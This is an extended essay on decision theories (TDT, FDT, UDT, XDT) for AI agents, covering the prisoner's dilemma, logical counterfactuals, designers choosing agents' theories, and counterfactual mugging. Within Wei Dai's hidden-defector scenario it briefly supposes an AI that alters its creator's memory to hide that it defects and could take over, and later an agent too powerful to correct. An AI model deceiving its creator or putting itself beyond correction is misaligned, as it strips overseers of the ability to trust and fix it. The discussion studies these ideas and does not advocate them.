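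Two agents that think they set both moves get 3 each, and two that think they set only their own get 1 each. When the two kinds meet, the agent that thinks it sets both moves gets 0 and its opponent gets 5. The choice between these two beliefs therefore has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma.

An agent doesn't have to adopt either extreme. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent's program outputs "cooperate", and let b be the probability that the other player cooperates if it outputs "defect". Cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 1 + 4b, so the agent should cooperate when

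```
3a > 1 + 4b
```

For an agent that sets both moves, a = 1 and b = 0, while for one that sets only its own, a = b. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that is sure to match the agent's move 90% of the time. In that case a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for defecting. If b is at least 0.5, defecting is at least as good as cooperating, whatever the value of a.

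TDT allows for partial connections of this kind. Yudkowsky's wording, quoted in the LessWrong post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), covers both the agent's own computation and "other computations dependent on that logical computation". The formula for the dilemma uses only a and b, which depend on what the program does with its data. The two outputs must match if the data are just cell numbers that the program never uses, but they may differ if the data include how much each prisoner dreads prison and the program weighs this.

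The commenter conceded that a player who knew how to infer the opponent's decision from its own wouldn't need to ask which computation it was. But a theory of logical uncertainty was missing, and it would have to handle what *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Yudkowsky replied that the problem wasn't specific to TDT, because someone who watched two other prisoners, knew parts of their source code and learned what one had chosen would also have to decide what to infer about the other.

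He was right that the observer needs the same kind of inference, but the observer needs less of it. She learns one true output and needs only the probability that goes with it. The agent needs both a and b, although its program will produce only one of the two outputs. It also has to find them with limited computing power, before it finishes calculating what it will do.

By 2019 researchers had some of this. In the comments below *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski points to logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements without requiring the reasoner to know everything that follows from what it knows. He adds that he and others had so far used it only to define a kind of conditional probability, which is closer in spirit to EDT than to a true account of what would happen if the program's output were different. Soares and Fallenstein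 report a similar gap for causal graphs with added logical links. It wasn't clear how to draw those links, or how a change at one node should spread along them.

### Two calculators with opposite minus signs

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two machines run the same program for a better theory to describe. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. The foreign one is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. After 3 + 4, the ordinary calculator displays 7 and the foreign one −7.

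If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But people in the foreign land may write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, in which case both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how somebody interprets their inputs and outputs. If so, someone facing Newcomb's problem should take one box under one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and both boxes under another.

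He expects the same trouble for any account of when two algorithms are merely similar. Most theories of physical computation match a system's physical states to the steps of a computation, and many such matchings are usually possible. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If the agent supposed that its algorithm had a different output, it would then have to suppose a different economy too, and that difference could matter more than what is in the boxes.

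One commenter answered that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that a simple rule translates each one's outputs into the other's. If an agent outputs "two-box" and its simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the agent can still compare both of them taking two boxes with both of them taking one. The agent and the simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but those differences don't matter in Newcomb's problem.

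When another critic of FDT discussed the calculators on LessWrong in 2026, a commenter argued that they run the same algorithm because knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other displays. The commenter admitted that this test only works for programs that are hard enough to run for a shortcut to be noticeable, and 3 + 4 is too easy. But an agent uses the test to look for other instances of itself, and it doesn't know its own output while it is still deliberating.

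This solves the problem of the minus signs. Someone who sees 7 on the ordinary calculator can predict −7 on the foreign one, whatever people there mean by the sign. It also suggests that looking for "the same algorithm" was a mistake. Suppose a foreign prisoner's machine always sends the guards the opposite signal to the agent's, and the guards record it as the opposite move. Then a = 0 and b = 1, so cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 5. The agent should defect, even though the two machines are perfectly linked. The guards' records determine which signal counts as cooperation, so changing the notation doesn't change the payoffs.

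The US economy is a harder case, though the test helps there too. With enough ingenuity, one can match the states of almost any complicated object to the steps of almost any calculation. But if somebody has to run the agent's program first to build the matching, the matching doesn't help anyone find the program's output faster. Demski agrees that a successful theory must not make the economy depend on the agent in this way, and he regards this as one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory. He thinks that deciding other questions, such as whether an organism suffers, also requires facts about which computations are running.

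### Twins in red and blue rooms

The shortcut test passes too many cases if any kind of information counts. In the smoking lesion problem, knowing whether someone smokes helps you work out whether she has the lesion, yet under FDT she should still smoke. The critic of 2026 raised this difficulty with the example of a gene that makes people more likely to take both boxes. The critic argued that if followers of FDT asked only what they would expect on learning their own output, they would be following an updateless version of EDT.

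The commenter denied relying on statistics and described a dilemma between twins. The agent sits in a red room and its twin in a blue one. The agent's program is in the programming language C. The twin's is in an imaginary language, c, which is the same except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Assume that FDT outputs "cooperate" in the agent's situation. Some sequence of computing steps leads to this output.
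2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout that sequence. It is still a correct sequence, so FDT also cooperates when it is in the blue room and its twin is in the red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So the twin, running in c in the blue room, cooperates as well.
4. By the same steps, if FDT outputs "defect" in the agent's situation, the twin defects.

Cooperating therefore gives 3 and defecting gives 1, so the agent cooperates. It can't write out the sequence in full, because the sequence includes this reasoning and would have to be longer than itself. The proof requires only that swapping the colours leaves every step correct.

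The agent has derived a = 1 and b = 0 without first deciding what its program is, even though it and its twin have different data and differently written programs. Yudkowsky said sound inference would do this. But step 2 holds only if the program treats the two colours alike. If the program seeds its random numbers with the name of the room, or breaks ties alphabetically, it might not produce the swapped sequence.

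The proof also covers only twins that match exactly after the agent has made the swap and the translation. The same critic asked about a twin who is only similar to the agent. There may be no proof in either direction here, and the agent needs values of a and b between the extremes. Demski shows how such values might arise using MacAskill's example of a predictor who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Demski supposes that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with the agent's taking both boxes. If the agent supposes that it takes one box, it may also suppose that those 10% do. That weakens the connection greatly, and a change of 10% may not alter the forecast.

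Whether dependence comes in degrees also matters for MacAskill's complaint about discontinuity. He pictures a series of cases that begins with something like the lesion and ends with a full predictor, each slightly more like an agent than the one before. At some point FDT must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference. Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such switches, since a small change can reverse the ranking of two options worth 1 and 0.999. The reply works if a and b change gradually along the series, because the values of the options then change gradually too, and only the choice jumps. But if a thing either runs the agent's program or doesn't, the values themselves jump, and Demski's reply doesn't answer the complaint.

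### Supposing an output that the program does not give

One half of the twins' proof assumes that the agent cooperates, and the other half assumes that it defects. A program with no randomness gives only one of these outputs on a given input, so one of the assumptions is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is false.

Schwarz asks how anyone is supposed to reason from there. He notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when mathematicians suppose there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including a contradiction, and then reject the supposition. If a follower of FDT did the same, she would conclude that if her function recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, would hold a million, and would hold a round square. She would also conclude that her twin would both cooperate and defect, so she couldn't compare her options.

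Attaching probabilities may not limit what follows from the supposition, because she presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and those axioms may imply that her function doesn't have the supposed output. She would then be certain of the axioms while accepting something that contradicts them, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. MacAskill makes the related point that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so when he tries to picture a world in which a sum comes out differently, he pictures one without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value.

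Schwarz's remaining worry is about what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose the program cooperates on both prisoners' data. When one prisoner supposes that it defects on hers, should she also change its output on the other's data? If she holds that output fixed, she controls only her own move and should defect, but if she changes it too, she controls both moves and should cooperate. Schwarz points out that if outputs for other problems can also change, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

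Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions, but they call the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They observe that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change.

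The comparison fits an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, but it fits less well when the agent can prove things about its own behaviour. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it first proved that it would take the $5, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. That would look like a reason to take the $5. Decision theorists on LessWrong call such statements spurious counterfactuals, and the module that Yudkowsky called magic would have to exclude them.

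An agent could instead suppose something possible, such as that it used a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this variant of FDT but reject it because the predictor has modelled the function that the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to suppose that this function behaved differently, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

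Another proposal, which suits designed agents especially well, is for the agent to suppose that its programmers wrote different code, as they easily could have. But a world in which they did so may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that the left path always gives a reward of 10 and the right path 5. Programmers who wrote code that turned right despite this experience might live in a world where the right path usually gives 100. An agent that evaluated the right path by imagining that world would turn right and get 5 instead of 10.

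### What a designer can settle

A designer can decide what "this computation" means inside her own agent, which of its signals stands for which move, and a good deal about its copies. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish two cases. If she writes the code of an agent that will play against a perfect copy of itself, she causes both moves, and she should make it cooperate, because it gets 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. If somebody has already copied a cooperative agent and she can change only one of the two, she causes one move, and she should make that agent defect, because it then gets 5 instead of 3. Even a follower of CDT would agree in both cases, because the designer's influence on the players is causal.

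She can make the twins' proof easy for her copies to find by keeping cell numbers and room colours out of anything that might affect their choice. This makes the dependence real, which is better than telling the agents to assume it.

Designers who don't know each other could adopt a convention about what counts as the same program. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) describes a dilemma in which each player submits a program whose behaviour can depend on the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other is the same as itself and defects otherwise. If "the same" means the same text, nobody has to interpret any physical process. But the red-room agent and its twin would then defect against each other, since one is written in C and the other in c. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that simulate their opponents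 and respond in the same way to two programs that act alike. Either convention works only if each program has access to the other and other designers adopt the convention too.

Without such access, the designer has to estimate r, the probability that the other player's move is tied to her agent's so that the two always match. If players without this tie always defect, then a = r and b = 0, and her agent should cooperate if r is above 1/3. If they always cooperate, then a = 1 and b = 1 − r, and her agent should cooperate only if r is above 1/2. She can write her estimate of r into the agent, but the true value depends on code that other people wrote and on what that code computes.

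Her agent might correct a bad estimate if it played many rounds. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation's moves than to learn that the two are running on separate computers. In a single round, her agent has no earlier results to learn from. If she has told it to assume that its move is linked to that of a player that always defects, it cooperates and gets 0 instead of 1.

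## Two designers who must each build a player

A designer chooses her agent's decision theory as well as the estimates it works with, and she might use TDT or UDT to make that choice. In August 2009, two months before Hanson's objection, Wei Dai described a contest that tests whether she can use them this way, in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

Omega asks two skilled decision theorists, Alice and Bob, to build one AI each. Each AI first faces some problems alone, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks for $100 after a coin lands one way. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the AI a larger sum, but only if it predicted that the AI would hand over the $100 when asked. The two AIs then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other, and neither can see the other's source code.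 Each designer receives their own AI's total score.

Wei Dai didn't think it irrational for people to defect in a one-shot dilemma, and he assumed that Alice and Bob would. In that case they should also want their AIs to defect. Bob's AI can't read the code that Alice writes, so she treats its move as fixed, and whatever that move is, she always does better if her own AI defects.

But Alice also wants her AI to take one box in Newcomb's problem. An AI running TDT would do so, but it might also cooperate with Bob's AI if both run TDT and know it. She could add an exception to TDT for this one game. Wei Dai disliked exceptions and took the need for one as a sign that TDT was not the final answer. Without an exception, a TDT agent would defect here only if it believed that the other AI doesn't run TDT, which is false, or that the two AIs' outputs are independent. He didn't see how it could believe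 they were independent.

Yudkowsky asked why anyone would want the AIs to defect. Wei Dai answered that he didn't want it, but that the rules made it inevitable. The designers were the real players, and the AIs only carried out their strategies.

### Doing what the creator would want

Wei Dai looked for a single rule that would give Alice everything she wanted, and arrived at "do what my creator would want me to do". He later called it exceptionless decision theory, or XDT.

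He explained it with a lookup table. If Alice had unlimited time and computing power when she built her AI, she could skip the decision theory and write down the best output for every input the AI might receive. Nobody could do this in practice, since inputs of only 300 bits would require about 10^90 entries. An AI that follows XDT instead works out what Alice would have entered in the table for the input it has received, and returns that.

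Alice would choose the entries using her own decision theory, so the AI's behaviour depends on that theory. Wei Dai conjectured that if the creator follows TDT when she writes the code, an XDT AI will behave exactly like a TDT AI. If she follows CDT, the XDT AI will take one box in Newcomb's problem and defect in the one-shot dilemma. He also expected the AI with a CDT creator to be reflectively consistent, meaning it would see no reason to rewrite its own decision procedure.

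One commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. XDT does tell the AI what to do, but only once somebody has specified how its creator decides. Another commenter objected that an AI's creator runs on a brain, not a decision theory, and that how she happens to think has no bearing on what would make a good AI. Wei Dai replied that one AI can create another, and then the creator does have a decision theory. If the creator is human, the AI could try various decision theories, priors and utility functions and use whichever mixture best approximated her. He wanted to see what followed from asking for an AI to which its creator would never want to add an exception, and he wasn't recommending the design.

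### Designers who reason alike

Yudkowsky thought Wei Dai's case for defection contradicted itself. Wei Dai had argued that any skilled designer in this contest would want an AI that defects, and also that the two designers' decisions were logically independent. But if we can predict both designers' choices from one argument, that argument connects their decisions. Alice and Bob can each learn something about the other's conclusion by reaching their own, even though nothing physical passes between them.

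He gave the example of alien civilisations whose AIs meet in space. If the first three pairs of AIs cooperated, Wei Dai would expect the fourth pair to cooperate too, although no pair had contact with the others. Yudkowsky's explanation was that different species end up reasoning similarly, just as they would find the same factors of 123,456 in different galaxies. He added that anyone who predicts that strangers will defect is already guessing the outputs of their source code without having read it.

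Suppose Alice and Bob must each choose between plain TDT and TDT with a hidden exception that makes it defect, and that a plain TDT agent expects its opponent to be one too. Their choice of design is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, with the same pattern of scores. A designer who follows CDT adds the exception, while one who follows TDT leaves it out if she thinks the other designer will reason as she does.

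Yudkowsky also denied that Alice needs an exception to protect her AI. An AI that follows TDT cooperates only if the other player's move depends closely enough on its own. If many designers hide exceptions in their code, a TDT agent that knows this will defect. Wei Dai had suggested that an AI built by humans should defect against one built by a long-lost alien race that cares only about making paperclips, if neither AI can prove what code it runs. Yudkowsky answered that whenever he ought to program an AI to defect, a simple TDT agent would work out for itself that it should defect. Wei Dai came to agree about the aliens, because a TDT agent that thinks few alien designers use TDT will expect to meet a defector.

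Another participant doubted that TDT agents would always cooperate, even if each knew the other was a TDT agent. If one player always cooperates and the other defects 20% of the time, the first gets 2.4 on average and the second gets 3.4. Both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, and no other arrangement would be better for both. Two agents could therefore bargain over who gets the larger share. A commenter asked Yudkowsky how to calculate the outcome of an arbitrary, lopsided game in which one side's payoffs are human lives and the other's are paperclips. In the symmetrical dilemma, at least, two identical programs with equivalent information have no obvious way to settle on different roles, so mutual cooperation is the natural result. Alice and Bob can't count on this result because they write their programs separately.

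### The designer who defects alone

Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky by imagining that the designers do all tend to build cooperators, except for one. A brain lesion makes this designer defect without knowing it, but leaves his skill at building AIs intact. His AI defects against all the others, so it "would take everyone else's lunch money" and perhaps even take over the world. This raises the question of why the designer with the lesion does best if cooperation is the smart choice.

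A commenter answered that he is lucky. Nobody can copy him by giving themselves a lesion, because deciding to do that is a way of deciding to defect, and other designers may decide the same. Yudkowsky added that such lesions have to be rare and unpredictable, because the TDT agents would stop cooperating if people could foresee that a noticeable number of designers would build defectors.

Wei Dai then replaced the lesion with something much more likely, a disagreement. In his version, Yudkowsky persuades everyone except one stubborn designer, who pretends to be persuaded and secretly builds an AI that defects. To remove the last evidence, the AI alters its creator's memory so that he believes he built a TDT agent. This designer had a different intuition and kept it, rather than following an argument that the others would also follow.

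With the payoffs used so far, one can work out how much he gains. Let p be the share of AIs that run TDT, and suppose the rest always defect. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart, but everyone knows p. A TDT agent treats its move as tied to those of the other TDT agents, so it expects 3p from cooperating and 1 from defecting. As before, it cooperates when 3p is greater than 1, which means when p is above one third. A hidden defector gets 5 from each TDT agent that cooperates and 1 from each fellow defector:

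```
Hidden defector:  5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p
```

| Share running TDT | What TDT agents do | TDT agent's average | Hidden defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | Cooperate | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 60% | Cooperate | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 90% | Cooperate | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Whenever the TDT agents cooperate, the hidden defector earns 1 + p more than they do. By their own calculation, the TDT agents are still right to cooperate, because they would get only 1 if they all defected. But if new designers copy whichever kind of AI is earning more, the share of TDT agents falls until it reaches one third, and then everybody defects. A few TDT agents among many hidden defectors wouldn't spread in the same way, because they would also defect and earn 1 like everyone else, so nobody would have a reason to copy them.

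Wei Dai set out a similar argument in eleven numbered steps, without these figures. Yudkowsky agreed with steps three to nine, which include the claim that AIs without TDT will do better than AIs with it, though the TDT agents limit their losses by cooperating only when enough others do.

One of these steps is about how much damage a defector can do. Suppose a lone cooperator loses L instead of getting 0. Cooperating is then worth 3p − L(1 − p), and the threshold for p rises from 1/3 to (1 + L)/(3 + L). For cooperating to be the better choice, more than 80% of the AIs must run TDT if L is 7, and more than 98% if L is 97. Wei Dai was thinking of defectors that use their winnings to gather more resources or to reproduce. If a single defector can eventually take everything, the threshold is close to 100%.

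Wei Dai and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how many designers would build TDT agents. Dai doubted that nearly all of them would. He thought evolution could not have produced TDT, and he saw no reason for evolved minds to adopt it when they heard about it. Yudkowsky expected designers with many different starting points to converge on it, but he thought it best to let the AIs calculate the exact proportion.

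### How many designers decide together

A designer's choice also depends on how many others will choose as she does. Wei Dai divided the designers in his imagined universe into types. Some find Yudkowsky's intuition obvious and build TDT agents, while others find Wei Dai's obvious and build defectors. A third type, in which he put LessWrong readers, has no strong intuition and tries to work out the answer.

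Let t be the share who will build TDT agents in any case, and s the share of undecided designers who will all reach the same conclusion. If the undecided designers build TDT agents, the share of TDT agents is t + s and each earns 3(t + s), provided that this is more than 1. If they build hidden defectors and t is above one third, the remaining TDT agents go on cooperating and each of the new defectors earns 1 + 4t. Building TDT agents is better when

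```
3(t + s) > 1 + 4t,   that is, when   s > (1 + t)/3
```

If t is 40%, the undecided designers gain by building TDT agents only if they make up more than about 47% of all designers. If t is 50% or more, the group can't be large enough to gain. If t is below one third and the undecided designers defect, the others won't keep cooperating, and everyone earns 1. The undecided designers have the most reason to build TDT agents in this case, because cooperation would collapse without them, and they should do so whenever t + s is above one third.

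Wei Dai reached the qualitative conclusion that undecided designers do better by building defectors if their group is small enough. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky similarly suggested that members of a small group whose decisions are linked with one another, but not with those of outsiders, might be able to defect and get away with it. However, nobody can join such a group on purpose. If designers in a large group try to separate themselves by acting on something random, the others will have the same idea, and they will all still be deciding together. If every small group decides to exploit its smallness, they too form one large group.

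Yudkowsky therefore suggested that uncorrelated decisions may be a non-renewable resource, and that a designer shouldn't carelessly build an AI whose choices are more closely correlated with strangers' choices than her own already were. He was very unsure about this and said he wouldn't try to exploit it in real life. Still, this is design advice that comes from TDT, and it goes against the simplest advice one might expect from the theory, which is to build TDT agents and let them cooperate.

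### Entering a defector on purpose

In the discussion below the same post, Wei Dai described a simpler contest. Omega already has two AIs that run TDT, and a designer submits a third. Omega shows the third AI's code to the other two, then picks two of the three to play the dilemma without saying which. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0.

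Suppose the designer enters a CDT agent. Each TDT agent knows that, if it plays, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT agent or the new entry. Cooperating gets it 2.5 on average (half of 5) and defecting gets it 1, so it cooperates. The CDT agent defects and gets 6 whenever it plays a TDT agent, while a TDT entry would cooperate and get 5. Because the other AIs see the submitted code, the designer's choice affects them causally as well as logically. Wei Dai concluded that she should enter the CDT agent whichever of the two theories she follows.

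Wei Dai took this to show that TDT isn't reflectively consistent, since a designer who follows it prefers to build an agent that doesn't. Yudkowsky conceded that the contest was outside the class of problems for which he had claimed consistency. In that class, an agent's algorithm affects its payoff only through what the agent decides. In this contest, the algorithm also affects the payoff in another way, because the TDT agents respond to how the entry's decision depends on theirs.

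Yudkowsky still had doubts about the example. He asked how two TDT agents got into the contest if entering a CDT agent is always the sensible thing to do. The TDT agents might also adopt a policy of defecting whenever the designer enters a CDT agent. She would then get 1 by entering a CDT agent and 5 by entering a TDT agent, so she would choose TDT. But if she enters the CDT agent anyway, the TDT agents get 1 instead of the 2.5 they would get by cooperating. Each side would like the other to treat its policy as already fixed. Yudkowsky had no theory of who gets to go first, and he listed this among TDT's open problems.

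Wei Dai changed the rules so that Omega creates the TDT agents only after the designer has submitted her AI, and gives them its code as a known fact. Yudkowsky replied that the agents could still infer that somebody had chosen the code. He compared the submitted AI to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it, which may win but isn't therefore more rational than its opponents. A card that reads "take only box B" does better in Newcomb's problem than a CDT agent. Yudkowsky was interested in who writes the card and why. The designer who writes "D" has predicted how TDT agents will respond to it, so her own reasoning resembles TDT more than the card does.

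The threat to punish defectors works only on designers who anticipate it. Another commenter imagined two identical populations of TDT agents. Alice is born into one and runs TDT like everybody else, while Bob is born into the other with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT. Nobody can see the difference, and both children play many anonymous prisoner's dilemmas. Bob does better than Alice, and no policy of the others could have deterred a mutation. The commenter asked what would keep mutants like Bob rare.

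Wei Dai still considered this kind of case a puzzle in 2023, when he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. The argument for these theories had relied partly on the claim that a CDT agent would want to become more like a UDT agent, but a CDT agent that finds itself hidden among cooperators would not want to.

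These cases show that a TDT agent isn't always the best thing to build. In both contests, a designer can still use TDT to decide what to build, because it lets her work out when a defector would earn more. But the cases undermine the hope that a designer who follows TDT will always choose to build an agent that follows it too.

### An agent that rewrites itself at seven

A designer can also be an earlier version of the agent it designs. One example is Yudkowsky's CDT agent that can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. This case is simpler because there is no rival designer.

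The rewritten agent takes one box if the predictor read its code after seven, and both boxes if she read it before then. Yudkowsky called this agent "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT" in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

People who favour two boxes seem to make the same distinction when asked as designers. In a comment on *Prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, a LessWrong user reported asking a few of them to write a program to play Newcomb's problem, where Omega would read the program before filling the boxes. They said they would write one that takes one box. The commenter called a CDT agent that has rewritten itself "CDT++".

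In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent at seven o'clock has less reason to change. Suppose it must write one rule for opponents that it can't tell apart. A share v of them will read its new code and copy its move, and the rest will choose without regard to it. The agent writes "cooperate" only if v is above one third when the rest never cooperate, or above one half when they always do, which are the same thresholds as for tied moves. If nobody can read the code, v is 0 and the agent writes "defect", even if all its opponents are TDT agents, because a CDT agent gains nothing by becoming a cooperator unless it can show somebody that it has. Wei Dai stressed this point against Yudkowsky's expectation that many kinds of agent would converge on TDT.

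Yudkowsky agreed that a pure CDT agent wouldn't turn itself into a pure TDT agent. At seven, it would treat even the proportions of different agents in the wider population as already settled. But he thought a human designer would find it silly to write one rule for predictors who looked at 6:59 and another for those who looked a minute later. Common sense suggests that if the new procedure is better, the agent should have been using it all along, but nothing in CDT would lead the agent to this thought.

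The time on the clock matters only because that is when the agent acts as a designer. If it had rewritten itself at six, it would have adopted the better rule for the predictor who looked at 6:59 as well. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people would find the recommendations less strange if they thought of them as something like cooperating with their past selves, and not as part of decision theory. The agent that rewrites itself would then have to choose which past self to cooperate with. Its self at seven wanted it to take both boxes from the 6:59 predictor, while its self at six would have wanted it to take only one.

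### A worse theory or odd preferences

A commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested that one could describe the agent, after it has rewritten itself, as having the ideal decision theory but peculiar preferences. It would prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 in every Newcomb's problem set before a certain date, and otherwise want what its maker wanted.

The two descriptions can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a TDT agent that cares about money also has a bonus in its utility function for taking both boxes when the forecast dates from before seven. If the bonus is worth more than $979,000, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000, this agent takes both boxes in exactly the cases where the rewritten CDT agent does. The philosopher Schwarz also considers an engineer who changes an agent's utility function instead of its decision theory.

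The commenter remarked in passing that the distinction between algorithm and preference is arbitrary, like the one between code and data. Hanson made the same objection in October about the whole agent. If it applies here too, it is harder to claim that one decision theory does better than another, because any apparent loss might be something the agent wanted.

Yudkowsky saw no advantage in talking this way. A TDT agent acts to get a million dollars in every version of Newcomb's problem, so a short description of its preferences covers all of them. A description of the other agent's supposed preferences has to include the date of the forecast and the details of the agent's own algorithm. Yudkowsky preferred to say that this agent wants money and is losing. He argued that if "preference" could cover any behaviour, one could use it to describe the ripples in a pond.

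His answer gives us a reason to prefer one description, but it doesn't make the other false. A designer can do more, because she can change a part and see what happens. Suppose she replaces the file that contains the agent's preferences, so that it wants paperclips instead of dollars. If the odd treatment of early forecasts came from a bonus in that file, the bonus disappears and the agent starts taking one box from every predictor who rewards it in paperclips. If it came from the decision procedure, the agent keeps taking both boxes from predictors who made their forecasts early. The designer's split is useful here because she can use it to find which part to repair, while an onlooker who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell where the fault was.

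She may get only one chance to repair it. The commenter who raised the possibility of odd preferences argued that when a CDT agent rewrites itself, it stops losing what its designer wanted but can't recover what it has already lost. If the new agent becomes too powerful for anything outside it to interfere, any distortion it contains will be permanent. The commenter later wondered whether the new agent would prefer the smaller sum or just be indifferent to what happened before it was written, but in either case it wouldn't see anything to correct.

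### What a designer's theory passes on

XDT makes an AI's dependence on its creator explicit, but a creator's decision theory can shape any AI she builds. Suppose a predictor studied Alice last week and forecast, with 99% accuracy, what kind of program Alice would write. The predictor never looks at the AI itself. She put the million in box B if she expected Alice to write a program that takes one box.

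The forecast is already settled when Alice starts work, so if she follows CDT, she writes a program that takes both boxes and earns $11,000 on average. If she follows TDT, she supposes that her procedure for choosing a design also determined the forecast, so she writes a program that takes one box and earns $990,000 on average. Wei Dai's conjecture that an AI built by a CDT agent takes one box therefore holds only when the forecast depends causally on the finished AI.

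| What the AI faces | Built by a CDT designer | Built by a TDT designer |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor who reads its code | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| A predictor who studied the designer beforehand | Takes both | Takes one box |
| A dilemma with hidden code, against the AI of a designer who reasons as its own designer does | Defects | Cooperates |
| A dilemma with hidden code, against the AI of an unconnected designer | Defects | Defects |

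The designs differ only in how they treat things that are linked to the designer's reasoning but not caused by what she builds. A CDT designer leaves those links out, and her AI will have no reason to add them. A TDT designer includes them, but to do so she has to know what they are.

This is a problem for the designer reply, under which an agent may take its designer's split as given. Alice's AI can do that, but Alice herself has to decide, before she writes any code, which other designers are running the same procedure as she is. Suppose 40% of designers are certain to build TDT agents. If she thinks that another 50%, herself included, will decide as she does, she should build a TDT agent, which earns 2.7 against 2.6 for a hidden defector. If she thinks that only 20% will, a TDT agent earns 1.8 and she should build the defector. Two designers who both follow TDT and agree about everyone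 else could therefore build different machines, one a TDT agent and the other a defector, because they disagree about which computation they are.

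## Counterfactual mugging and whose beliefs the built agent acts on

A machine gets its starting probabilities from whoever built it, so Alice's and Bob's AIs inherit beliefs as well as a decision theory from their designers. An agent that follows UDT evaluates its options using its starting probabilities, without updating them on the evidence. Updating would usually lead to the same act, but in counterfactual mugging, one of the problems in Alice and Bob's contest, it would lead to the opposite one.

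### Wei Dai's program for the mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in the March 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. If a fair coin lands one way, Omega, who is honest, asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, she pays the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that it would have handed over the $100. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it can't sign a binding contract to pay beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again.

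In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai writes the game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and Omega asks for the money on heads. Slightly tidied, it reads:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and omega_predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
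```

S is the agent's program. On tails nobody asks the agent for anything, but its balance still depends on what S would return on heads. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for paying to be the better choice. Suppose she predicts "pay" with probability a if the agent would pay, and with probability b if it would refuse. Paying costs $100 half the time and, in the other half, raises the chance of getting $10,000 by a − b, so it is better whenever a − b is above 1%. Being right 51% of the time about both kinds of agent is enough, since a − b is then 2%.

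These averages give equal weight to both sides of the coin. But when the agent has to choose, it knows the coin landed on heads, and on heads it keeps $100 by refusing and nothing by paying. If h is the weight the agent gives to heads, paying is better when

```
10,000 × (1 − h) > 100 × h,   that is, when   h < 100/101
```

An agent that has updated on what Omega told it sets h to 1 and refuses to pay, while one that keeps h at one half pays. The 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the one-half probabilities in this calculation come from, since the agent no longer believes them.

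Nesov asks readers to consider the situation from their own point of view before the toss. A commenter replied that the coin had already landed and the game would not be repeated, so the average no longer applied. This objection is hard to answer for a person who had never thought about Omega before the toss. But a machine's builder had to decide how the machine would respond to such requests. If she will receive whatever it earns and thinks that Omega may one day toss a fair coin, she expects to gain $4,950 per game by building a machine that pays. Paying is therefore best from the builder's position when she writes the code, and UDT has the machine keep choosing from that position.

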